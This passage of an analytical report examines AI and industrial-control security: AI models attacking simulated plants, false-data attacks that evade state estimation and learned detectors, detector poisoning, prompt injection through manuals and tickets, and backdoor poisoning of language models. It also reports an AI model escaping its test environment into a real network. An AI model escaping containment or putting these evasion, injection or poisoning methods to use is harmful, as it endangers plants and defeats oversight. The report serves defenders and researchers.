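Firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models or drew attention to unusual activity, but the models often found another route. One controller initially rejected a command to stop. In another run, a setting on the equipment prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Such settings are inexpensive and work whether a person or an AI sends the command.

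### Puzzles and test ranges

In 2025 the robot-security company Alias Robotics entered an AI system in Dragos's annual competition, where teams solve security puzzles about industrial equipment. The puzzles covered industrial protocols, PLCs from several manufacturers and operator interfaces. Alias Robotics, which sells the system, says the AI reached the top ten with minimal human intervention, although it took part only in the first 24 hours. This is respectable evidence that AI can handle a variety of OT equipment, but every puzzle in such a contest is designed to have a solution, and no operator is watching for trouble.

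The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no product to promote, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to complete a long attack. One of them, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. No model had completed it until May 2026, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten attempts. The same model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts.

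Ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a 30% rate would be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly, since ten independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. An attacker could also try ten different plants once each and expect to get into about three. But the networks in these ranges had no active defences, and the model started with access to them. In a real plant, an early failure might alert the staff and spoil the later attempts.

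AISI also estimates how fast models are improving. It finds the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks would become almost six times as long in a year, compared with less than three times at the earlier rate. Two models then exceeded the faster trend. The tasks test separate skills, such as analysing software. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, so the estimate is least certain for the longest tasks.

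AI models made another large jump within months. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range with stronger security controls and no attack route planted by its designers. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came third in Booz Allen's original index, never solved it. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for the tests, so the ordinary versions would not perform as well for members of the public. Still, defenders can no longer safely assume that a better-protected network will stop an AI model working alone.

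Simulated networks differ from real ones, but the ability to attack them carries over to some extent. Booz Allen cites an incident in July 2026 in which an AI model escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. Across industry as a whole, the damage does not yet match the test results. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that British officials see far more software flaws coming to light, but that experts have not yet observed a corresponding rise in their exploitation. The headline of *Cyber chief*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The forecast seems cautious if it includes attacks in which AI only assists, since Monterrey and the Siemens campaign were both in 2026. It is more informative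 if it means attacks that AI carries out largely by itself.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same abilities. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), part of the US Department of Energy, reconstructs known attacks on a realistic model of a water treatment plant. In the summer of 2025, its researchers had Claude do this work. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports PNNL's estimate that a reconstruction took three hours instead of several weeks. When one of the tools the researchers had supplied failed, Claude achieved the same result with another known technique.

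A defender who can stage an attack in three hours instead of weeks can change a firewall rule in the morning and repeat the attack in the afternoon, rather than testing perhaps once a year. The researchers first had to build software around the model, so a utility that only bought a subscription could not expect to save as much time. The experiment also did not measure whether a plant became safer, which depends on someone fixing the weaknesses the exercise reveals. Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in showing that it helps defenders. The model in the experiment is now several generations old, so current models could save both attackers and defenders more time.

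Detection and response are harder to automate because a wrong action can stop the plant. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a research agent trained on 14 days of network traffic. It uses six counts of data packets to decide whether to reboot a live industrial process. Two weeks of traffic doesn't capture seasonal changes. A waterworks runs differently in a dry August than in a wet November, and an agent trained on only one may mistake the other for an attack.

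Leaving every decision to people is also risky if an AI can reach the control zone in 16 minutes. Forescout recommends that owners decide in advance which responses they will let software carry out, within what limits, and how staff can reverse them. By these criteria, cutting off a supplier's remote connection is a good candidate because staff can restore it with little harm, while opening a breaker or restarting a furnace is a poor one.

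AI attackers can also be easy to notice. In Forescout's test, the controller crashed repeatedly before the exploit worked, and Forescout suggests that defenders look for repeated crashes and unexpected outgoing messages. That helps only where someone is monitoring the equipment, as is the case at roughly half of the plants Dragos assesses, by its figures.

Another approach is to mislead the attacker. The product that Booz Allen launched with its index scatters false clues through a network to draw an attacker's AI towards decoys, where it wastes time and reveals how it chooses its next move. ExecutiveBiz reports that the product can then use the customer's existing firewalls to contain the intruder. Decoys suit OT because the owner can add them without altering a 15-year-old controller. They have also had some success against ordinary attackers, since the security product that stopped the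 wiper at Poland's large heat plant worked by watching decoy files. It is unclear whether decoys will keep fooling AI models as the models improve, and the companies that sell decoys have a commercial interest in saying they will.

The evidence that AI improves the investigation of OT incidents is thinner. Alspach's experts believe that AI gives security teams abilities they never had, which is plausible for work such as searching months of records or explaining an unfamiliar protocol. But this is their professional opinion, and at least one works for a company that sells security services. AI also cannot examine records that no longer exist, such as the controller logs lost at the smaller Polish heat plant.

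### Who gets the strongest models

If attackers and defenders gain the same abilities, it matters who gets them first. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it released the model only to selected organisations, under Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before comparable tools became widely available. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* lists the participants as major technology, cybersecurity and financial organisations, the Linux Foundation, and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

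This favours sectors with large software teams. A bank can use such a model on its own code the same week, but a small waterworks has no code of its own to examine and no staff to do it. It has to benefit through the companies that make its controllers and the components inside them. That could work well for shared software like Treck's or CODESYS's, where one fix by the supplier eventually protects customers in many industries. Such fixes don't remove a default password or a forgotten modem, which the operator or its integrator usually has to deal with.

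The head start was also short. In early May, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated company attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos. An owner who can install patches only at a yearly shutdown would probably not have had a shutdown in that month.

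Booz Allen's results suggest two further limits to controlling access. If supporting software can bring a weaker model close to the strongest one, withholding the strongest delays attackers less than its lead in the rankings implies. Some of the models in the index are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without the developer's supervision, and nobody can withdraw them. Safeguards in commercial models help to some extent, but the Monterrey intruder still used ordinary commercial products. Safeguards can also differ between versions of a model. OpenAI's general model refused one of Booz Allen's tasks, while a version tuned for security work carried it out.

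Restricted access still has some value. Most criminals will use whatever is convenient, and even a few months' delay helps an organisation that can patch in days. The delay is worth much less to a power station, which cannot patch that quickly.

### More flaws, the same shutdowns

Software makers are now fixing very large numbers of flaws. Martin quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that major technology providers fix hundreds in a single update, and that the project behind the Linux operating system had patched more than a thousand in a month. Horne says AI is letting people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

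Faster fixes from AI protect an office much sooner than a plant. *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* (Medairy and Turner, 2026) gives 14 days as the upper end of the time a firm typically takes to install patches. Suppose AI cuts the time a manufacturer needs to find and fix a flaw from 90 days to 10. An office that installs the patch within 14 days is then protected within 24 days instead of 104, a reduction of 77%. A plant that can patch only during one shutdown a year waits six months on average, so it is protected after about 192 days instead of 272, a reduction of only 29%. Medairy and Turner, who write for Booz Allen's own magazine, add that many old systems may not be patchable at all.

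A plant could become less safe for a while if AI helps people find more flaws in its equipment. Attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, and AI can help them turn that information into an attack. If makers disclose 10 flaws a year in a plant's equipment and the plant takes six months to install each patch, it has an average of five publicly known, unpatched flaws at any time. If AI raises the number of disclosures to 50 a year, the average rises to 25. Many of these flaws existed all along, and finding them is better in the long run, but disclosure saves attackers the work of discovering them. The extra patches also need testing, usually by the same few engineers.

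On 1 December, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Few plants could patch that quickly without skipping the tests that keep a bad patch from stopping production. Reducing exposure is more practical, because an owner can usually put a firewall in front of a mobile modem without stopping the pump behind it. The firewall also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

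Owners have more patches than they can install, so many have reasonably left until last the flaws that only a specialist could exploit. Forescout gave similar advice after an earlier project in which its researchers showed how an attacker could override the safety system of a movable bridge. It told most organisations that such attacks should not be near the top of their list. It now thinks they should reconsider and rank flaws by whether an attacker can reach the device and what the device controls. A flaw in an unreachable controller that runs a fountain can wait until the next shutdown or later, however easy it is to exploit.

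## What goes wrong when AI is part of industrial control?

Using AI in a plant introduces new risks, some of which don't involve an attacker. CISA and its partner agencies described these risks in guidance issued in December 2025 but gave no accident rates. The examples below are therefore hypothetical, except where they refer to a named incident or test.

### Risks in the joint guidance

Model drift can begin with a change outside the computer system. For example, suppose a district heating company trains a model to forecast demand, and its customers later insulate their homes. The model keeps predicting the old, higher demand, so the company burns too much fuel. The error is easy to miss because nothing crashes and the forecasts still look plausible.

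Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, measured how much accuracy a detector of power-grid attacks loses over time. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over five kinds of attack and normal operation (a perfect score is 1). The detector scored 0.96 when the researchers shuffled the recordings before dividing them into training and test data. When they trained it on earlier data and tested it on later data, as a plant would have to, the average fell to 0.88 and the worst result was 0.77. Part of the fall occurred because shuffling had inflated the first score by putting near-copies of the same moment into both sets. Four other types of model also lost between 0.05 and 0.12, so choosing a different model would not have solved the problem. Each recording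 lasted only minutes, so the test provides little evidence about drift over a year.

AI can also be wrong from the start. Language models sometimes invent plausible answers, which is called hallucination. Staff at a chemical works would notice if a model told them to close a valve that does not exist, but they might not notice if it named the wrong one of two similar valves. Such errors are harder to find if nobody can tell how the model reached its output. Hoque and colleagues examined how their detector worked and found that it relied most on the number and total size of the messages on the network. Because they had a separate recording for each kind of attack, the detector may have learned to recognise the recording session instead of the attack, and its score alone would not have shown this.

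False alarms are a more ordinary kind of wrong output. In another test, Hoque and colleagues ran a detector on two-minute periods of real traffic from substation equipment. It raised a false alarm in 2.4% of normal periods, which would be about six in an eight-hour shift and 6,300 in a year of continuous operation. If the site suffered one real attack that year, staff would have to take that alarm seriously after dismissing thousands of false ones. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can cause further mistakes.

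AI can also bypass a safety procedure, particularly if it is allowed to change limits as well as settings. Suppose a cannery uses AI to get more cans through its steriliser. Shorter heating times raise output, and an AI that can edit the minimum time may lower it until some cans leave the line unsafe to eat. An attacker who tampers with the model could cause the same result. CISA advises particular caution with AI that acts directly on controls, because a problem can grow before operators know about it. A separate safety system that the AI cannot change still protects the process.

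Companies can lose manual skills even without AI, as Colonial Pipeline had by 2021. AI could speed up this loss, because people who mainly approve recommendations get little practice at making decisions. They may also miss a danger that the AI has missed. The loss of skill stays hidden while the AI works, until an outage, when operators need those skills most.

The data that AI needs can be valuable to others. A vaccine maker's temperatures and flow rates may reveal how it makes its product. Such readings used to matter only briefly, but CISA points out that a model trained on them may retain traces of them much longer. Network diagrams and control logic stay useful to an attacker for years. Staff can expose this information without a formal AI project, for instance by pasting a faulty control program into a public chatbot. Thapa and colleagues call such unapproved use "shadow AI".

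Finally, some suppliers now build AI into their equipment, and the AI may need an internet connection to work. A hospital that buys a new cooling system could find that the energy-saving mode depends on the supplier's cloud service. The hospital then has another outside connection to protect, and it may lose the feature if the supplier has an outage or stops supporting the product. The hospital also may not know which model the supplier uses, where the model runs or how many other customers share it.

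### Why false readings can pass a consistency check

Plants often guard against faulty sensors by checking the readings against one another. Suppose two pipes carrying 3 and 4 litres a second join into one. A meter on each pipe and a third on the combined flow should read 3, 4 and 7. If an attacker changes the third reading to 8, the numbers no longer add up and the check raises an alarm. But if the attacker also changes the first reading to 4, the meters show 4, 4 and 8, which do add up, so the check raises no alarm.

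Power companies use a larger version of this check, called state estimation, to work out what is happening across a grid from thousands of imperfect readings. In its simple form, the model is

z = Hx + e

Here z lists the meter readings, x lists the true quantities the operator wants to know, and e lists small measurement errors. H is a table showing how each reading depends on the true quantities. For the pipes, x contains the two branch flows. The first two meters each measure one branch and the third measures their sum, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

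The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the readings and the values x̂ implies. If all the meters are equally reliable, the best fit for readings of 3, 4 and 8 is branch flows of 3.33 and 4.33 and a total of 7.67. Each reading differs from the fit by 0.33, which is suspicious if the meters are normally accurate to 0.1. For readings of 4, 4 and 8, the fit is perfect and the residual is zero.

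Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works in general. Suppose an attacker chooses any false change c in the true quantities and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

This equals the old residual, so the false readings pass any threshold that the original readings pass. In the pipe example, c is (1, 0) and a is (1, 0, 1), which changes the readings from 3, 4, 7 to 4, 4, 8.

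The proof also works for electric current, since the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it. It works for gas if the amount stored in the pipe is steady and the meters measure mass rather than volume, since gas can be compressed. A water company, a gas network and a power company can therefore have the same weakness even if they share no equipment or software.

However, the attacker needs to control enough meters. Changing just one of the three pipe readings creates a residual, so if any two meters are trustworthy, the check will reveal a false reading from the third. Protecting only the meter on the combined flow would not help, because an attacker could change the readings from 3, 4, 7 to 4, 3, 7. In most of Liu and colleagues' simulations on a standard 300-junction test grid, an attacker needed to control only 10 of the 1,122 meters to insert a chosen error into one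 quantity.

The attacker also has to know H, which for a grid means the layout and the electrical properties of the lines. Liu and colleagues concede that this information is hard to get. They also used a simplified, linear model of the grid. Hoque and colleagues tested the idea on the nonlinear model that operators use. Voltage angles help determine how much power flows along a line. An attacker with full knowledge shifted one estimated angle by four degrees, and the alarm statistic averaged 43.6 with and without the attack. Attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to catch, because they made large changes that did not agree with each other.

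False readings that agree with each other can still look unusual. If the flows in the two pipes have always risen and fallen together, for example, flows of 4 and 4 may be suspicious even though the total is correct. Hoque and colleagues built a test for such readings that learns which combinations of values occur in normal operation. On a grid with 14 junctions, it detected the attack in all 50 trials at every attack speed they tried. On a grid with 118 junctions, it detected only 48% of the slowest attacks, in which the false value rose by 0.02 degrees at a time. A test for sudden changes detected 14% of them.

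### Learned detectors under deliberate attack

Many newer anomaly detectors learn what normal readings look like instead of relying on an engineer's equations. A common type is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings. It reproduces unfamiliar readings less accurately, and a large error triggers an alarm.

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested such a detector on a simulated water network with 43 sensors and on an 82-sensor part of WADI, a real water test facility in Singapore. They compared two attackers. The white-box attacker knew the detector's design and settings and could test each false reading on a copy of the detector. The black-box attacker knew only the detector's general method, and trained a separate neural network on recordings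 of normal operation to make dangerous readings look harmless.

In the simulated network, the detector originally flagged 60% of the readings taken during an attack. Both attackers reduced this to 14% when they could alter any sensor's readings. At WADI, the white-box attacker cut detection from 68% to 12% by altering the readings of 4 of the 82 sensors. Replaying old readings worked very well when the attacker controlled every sensor. In the simulated network, it backfired when the attacker controlled only some of them, because the old readings clashed with the live ones.

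With control of every sensor and only 16 hours of normal readings from WADI, the black-box attacker reduced detection to 24%. This makes CISA's warning about exposed process data more serious, since ordinary operating records can be enough to build an attack. Erba and colleagues also tried both methods live at WADI. The detector had caught four of five process manipulations, but it caught none once the researchers concealed them.

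Other researchers soon found a similar weakness in a different detector. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises an experiment by Zizzo and colleagues on SWaT, a water treatment test plant in Singapore. The researchers hid real attacks from the detector by compromising an average of 2.87 of the 12 sensors it monitored.

More recent tests cover electricity and industrial machinery. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) attacked ten detectors on a simulated grid, using a year of demand data from PJM, a large American grid operator. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) used a hydraulic test rig on which AI judges the condition of a pump, a valve and other parts. The table compares these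 results with the earlier work and with Hoque and colleagues, who also attacked a learned detector.

| Test | Attacker's access | Comparison result | Under evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erba and colleagues, simulated water network | All 43 sensors, no knowledge of the detector's settings | 60% of attack readings flagged | 14% |
| Erba and colleagues, WADI | 4 of 82 sensors, full knowledge of the detector | 68% of attack readings flagged | 12% |
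| Hoque and colleagues, simulated 14-junction grid | Grid model and the detector's scores | Average F1 of 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Islam and colleagues, simulated 300-junction grid | 10–100% of sensors, no grid model or detector access | 43% flagged for the next most evasive attack | 16% |
| Chebolu and colleagues, hydraulic rig | One or two of 17 channels, full knowledge of the models | 96% of random changes flagged | 49% |

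These percentages measure different things, so they do not show which detector is best. Because half of the cases in this test were attacks, a detector that called every case normal would also score an F1 of 0.33. The score therefore does not mean that the detector caught a third of the attacks.

The experiment by Islam and colleagues is the most worrying for operators because the attacker needed so little. It learned approximate physical relationships from past readings of the sensors it controlled. It evaded 82% of detections when it controlled a tenth of the sensors and 78% when it controlled all of them. Although the detectors had been trained on examples of this attack, they flagged it only about three times as often as normal data.

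Islam and colleagues found that the attack also caused errors in the estimated demand at each junction, which added up to 22% of total demand. If the overestimates and underestimates were equal, the operator would see about 11% of demand in the wrong place. That could mislead the people who decide which power stations to run, but the researchers did not simulate a blackout.

*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) points out that false grid readings have to obey physical laws as well as fool the detector, so an attacker has to give up some effect to stay hidden. The results of Islam and colleagues partly support this. Detectors that also checked the physics did much better against most attacks. One simple method evaded an ordinary detector 90% of the time but its physics-checking version only 12% of the time. Against the new attack, however, even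 the strongest physics-checking detector missed 74%, so the trade-off still leaves room for attacks that are both harmful and hard to detect.

Chebolu and colleagues show that a detector can perform well in ordinary tests and still have large blind spots. Theirs caught 83% of random changes to a single channel. They then considered attackers who controlled up to four channels and wanted to alter one of the AI's judgements. They looked especially for falsely reassuring errors, such as judging a worn cooler to be in full working order. In 65% of the combinations they examined, some small change would alter the judgement with almost no effect on the detector. A version of the detector that used all the available measurements had no such blind spots. The attackers did not need the exact models, since attacks developed on substitutes trained on part of the data kept between about a third and all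 of their effect.

The same approach extends to transport. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who builds false sensor readings for a vehicle from recordings of normal driving. The attacker can insert these readings because older vehicle networks do not authenticate messages, and neither does Modbus.

These methods could make attacks on detectors more reusable. In 2009 the attacker needed a detailed plan of a particular grid. The newer attackers use software to work out the relationships from recordings, which requires much less knowledge of the industry. They still have to collect recordings at each site and gain control of some sensors there, which is much more than the intruders who stopped American water pumps in July 2026 had to do. A detector that catches only crude attackers is therefore still useful.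 All the tests used simulations, test facilities or a rig, so they do not show how often such an attack would succeed at a working plant.

#### Training against attacks, and attacks on training

One defence is to train the detector on examples of evasive attacks. When Hoque and colleagues did this for a grid where some lines had no meters, the detector caught 53% of evasive attacks, up from 26%, but its F1 score on ordinary data fell from 0.89 to 0.84.

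Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, report a more impressive 95% accuracy for SWaT, using detectors trained on normal data and 112,480 artificial attack samples. They tested the detectors on recordings that include real attacks, but only 12% of the recorded data shows an attack, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 88% accurate. Mustafa and colleagues also made the artificial samples by altering the same recorded attacks, so their result is weak evidence that the detectors would recognise a new kind of attack.

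Attackers can also target a detector's training data. A plant has to retrain its detector from time to time to correct for drift, and someone who can alter the stored data may be able to teach it that an attack is normal. This is called poisoning, and it doesn't require touching a live sensor. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors on SWaT data by mixing attack records into the supposedly normal training data. Adding attack records equal to 1% of the normal data cut the F1 score of the best detector, a neural network that examines sequences of readings, from 0.88 to 0.44. Another detector's score fell from 0.87 to 0.31.

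SWaT records one set of readings per second, so 1% of the main training set is only about 46 minutes of data. A clerk who mislabels an old incident could do similar damage by accident. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, though, because Ozbek and colleagues took the added records from the same attacks they later used for testing, and readings a second apart are nearly identical. To get the same effect, a real attacker would have to predict the later attack's readings almost exactly.

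Simpler detectors were much more resistant. Two of them started with lower scores, about 0.81, but lost no more than 0.07 in any test. A plant that chose the detector with the highest score on clean data would have picked one of the least resistant.

### Language models, hidden instructions and trust

Unlike a conventional detector, which takes in numbers, a language model takes in text and cannot reliably tell information from instructions. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. For example, an attacker could add a sentence to a pump manual telling any AI that reads it to recommend switching off the low-pressure alarm during start-up. When a technician later asks the plant's assistant how to restart the pump, the assistant retrieves the manual and may repeat the attacker's advice as if it were the manufacturer's.

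Maintenance tickets are an even easier way in, because many people can write them. If an assistant reads the tickets and can also change settings, anyone who can file one, including a contractor with no access to the control system, may be able to affect the machinery indirectly. CISA mentions prompt injection as a risk but reports no test of it in a plant.

The harm a hidden instruction can do depends on what the AI has permission to do. An assistant that only explains documents can mislead someone, but it cannot open a valve. GE Vernova's power-plant assistant is fairly well protected in this respect, since its language model mostly explains what fixed software has found. An agent that logs in with an engineer's account is far more dangerous because it has all the engineer's rights, including the right to load a new program onto a PLC, even if it only needs to read alarms. A supplier's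 VPN account with access to the whole plant poses the same problem, but an attacker using a hidden instruction does not need to steal the password.

Many companies plan to have a person approve whatever the AI proposes, and CISA recommends this for important decisions. This works only if the person checks the proposal. An operator who has seen an assistant give good advice two hundred times has little reason to spend ten minutes verifying the next recommendation, especially with alarms sounding. Researchers call this overreliance automation bias. False alarms cause the opposite problem, in which staff learn to ignore a system because it is so often wrong.

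Thapa and colleagues combine these risks in a scenario about an electricity grid. A transmission company uses a supplier's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise operators. The assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and the supplier's advisories. An attacker tampers with one of these sources or with a model update. While the grid is under stress, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure. The operator, who is tired, short of time and missing some of the facts, accepts the recommendation.

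The consequences then spread, even if no single component fails in an obvious way. The action may change protection settings or the assumptions used to decide which power stations to run, which puts more strain on neighbouring systems. Other software may reuse the same false information, so engineers take longer to find the cause.

The scenario is a plausible illustration, not a report of an incident or experiment. For the attack to succeed, at least five things have to happen: the attacker alters a source, the assistant retrieves it, the model follows it, the operator agrees, and the grid's protective equipment allows the action. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time; at 90% each, it succeeds about 59% of the time. Thapa and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenario, so a grid operator can't use it to judge which figure is closer.

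Some of these chances would be fairly easy to measure. Grid companies already train operators on simulators, so a company could add an assistant that occasionally gives dangerous advice and count how many operators follow it, with and without time pressure. It could also plant harmless instructions in its own manuals and record how often the assistant follows them. Until someone publishes such results, the evidence that false readings can fool a learned detector is much stronger than the evidence that a poisoned manual can lead an operator to damage a grid.

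## Can one AI model or provider become a weakness shared by many sectors?

Someone who hides a bad instruction in a pump manual can mislead the staff of one plant. Someone who corrupts the model behind the plant's assistant might mislead every plant that uses the same model, whether it makes bread or electricity. The fear that AI will give many industries a common weakness rests on three claims:

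1. Operators in different sectors adopt the same few models, clouds or suppliers' assistants.
2. A flaw, a poisoned update or an outage in one of these reaches all its users.
3. The users then go wrong in the same way and at about the same time.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A thousand plants could rent the same model, for example, and still make their mistakes in different months.

### Who supplies AI to industry

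Four large makers of industrial equipment have built AI assistants on the same service, Azure OpenAI, which is Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models. ABB describes it as part of the "backbone" of its Genix Copilot, which answers questions about a plant's equipment. Rockwell Automation (2024) uses it for an assistant that writes and explains PLC programs. Siemens uses it to process language for its Industrial Copilot, and says customers don't see this exchange. Schneider Electric has used it in tools for its staff and customers (Gibson, *Schneider Electric uses Azure OpenAI to help customers drive productivity and sustainability*).

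A factory that buys from both Siemens and Rockwell to avoid depending on one supplier may therefore depend on Microsoft and OpenAI for both assistants, perhaps without knowing it. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) argues that insurers likewise do not spread their risk by using several vendors if those vendors share an underlying model. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Policy Committee sees reliance on a few outside AI providers as a possible systemic risk, and argues that a single firm can neither see nor remove this dependence on its own.

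Industrial companies can choose from more than one AI supplier, however. Engineering Maintenance describes an assistant at the Brazilian glassmaker Vivix that combines a Siemens platform with Amazon's cloud and Anthropic's Claude. Suppliers can also change models. ABB's description still mentions GPT-4, which is now very old.

Language models are also a small part of industrial AI. The market-research firm IoT Analytics estimated in 2025 that generative AI, which includes language models, made up less than 5% of the market, while automated visual inspection had about 11%. Most of the value came from systems that use sensor data, machine vision and simulations, often running close to the machines. A bakery's camera model, trained on its own loaves, has little in common with a waterworks' demand forecast. The two may still share hardware, since IoT Analytics calls Nvidia's Jetson computers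 the de facto standard for AI at the industrial edge. The firm also expects generative AI to grow from 6% of industrial AI projects in 2024 to about a quarter of uses by 2030.

The claim that different sectors share AI suppliers is thus fairly strong for assistants that work with text and code, but weak for the AI closest to the machinery. Calculating how many plants would fail together requires knowing which plants rely on each model and what they use it for. Market share alone can be a poor guide, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

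### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Many AI services run in the same few clouds, so a cloud failure can disable them even if the models work properly. Amazon Web Services (AWS) began to fail in northern Virginia late on 19 October 2025, and the outage lasted about 14 and a half hours. Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of websites and apps went down, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*.

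AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that publishes network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. AWS runs three independent copies of this software for reliability, but two of them interfered with each other and caused the outage. One copy was running unusually late with an old list of addresses. Another published a newer list and began deleting outdated ones. The late copy then overwrote the new list with its old one, which the other copy deleted as outdated. This left no addresses, and engineers had to restore them by hand.

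The engineers restored the addresses in under three hours. By then, the system that starts new virtual servers had lost contact with many of its machines, and it did not work normally again until the afternoon. Virtual servers that were already running kept working. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could use those copies, but some users of a data-analysis service elsewhere in the world could not run queries because the service checked their logins through Virginia.

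AWS later switched off the address software worldwide, which suggests that other regions had the same bug. The failure stayed in one region because each region ran its own copy of the software. This separation limited the damage, much as a staged update would.

AWS lists the services that failed but not its customers' industries, so its account is not evidence that a factory or waterworks stopped. A plant that used the cloud only to predict breakdowns could have managed for a day without new predictions, but the failure would have been much more disruptive for a plant whose equipment waited for a cloud model's decisions.

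### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

A government can also remove a model that is working normally. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, it cut off everyone, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

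A month before the order, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) had listed a regulator pulling a model from the market as an event that could affect all the model's users at once. Insurers can estimate a hurricane's damage from its wind speed, but they have no comparable measure for the loss of a model.

The withdrawal probably did little harm to industrial operators. Anthropic had released the two models only three days earlier, too little time for a plant to test one and put it into service. Its other models stayed available, as Anthropic announced on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig names Claude Opus 4.8 among them. Losing a model that plants had used for a year would be more serious, because they would have to retest their procedures with the replacement.

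Organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in critical software had more to lose. Some American ones regained access after the government approved it on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce". A European grid company that relies on an American model could lose access to it because of a dispute it has no part in.

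### Poisoned training data

Users notice an outage immediately, but a poisoned model may seem to work normally for months. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many malicious training documents it takes to give a language model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. The researchers were mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

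Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

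For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to reach the 0.1% assumed in one earlier study. Publishing 250 web pages is easy by comparison, though a developer's filters might still discard them.

In tests with other behaviours, the number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, it made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

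This is good evidence that a small amount of text can poison a model, but weaker evidence that an attacker could sabotage industry this way. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from early training would survive a developer's later safety training, or whether 250 documents would be enough to train an AI agent to take a complicated harmful action. Their models were also much smaller than today's leading ones.

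A poisoned model behaves normally until it reads its trigger phrase, so ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor. The trigger also makes it harder to disable many plants at once, because plants that share the model would fail together only if the phrase reached all of them at about the same time. A phrase in one plant's maintenance ticket would affect only that plant, but one in a bulletin that a supplier sends to every customer could affect them all.

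### Do different models make the same mistakes?

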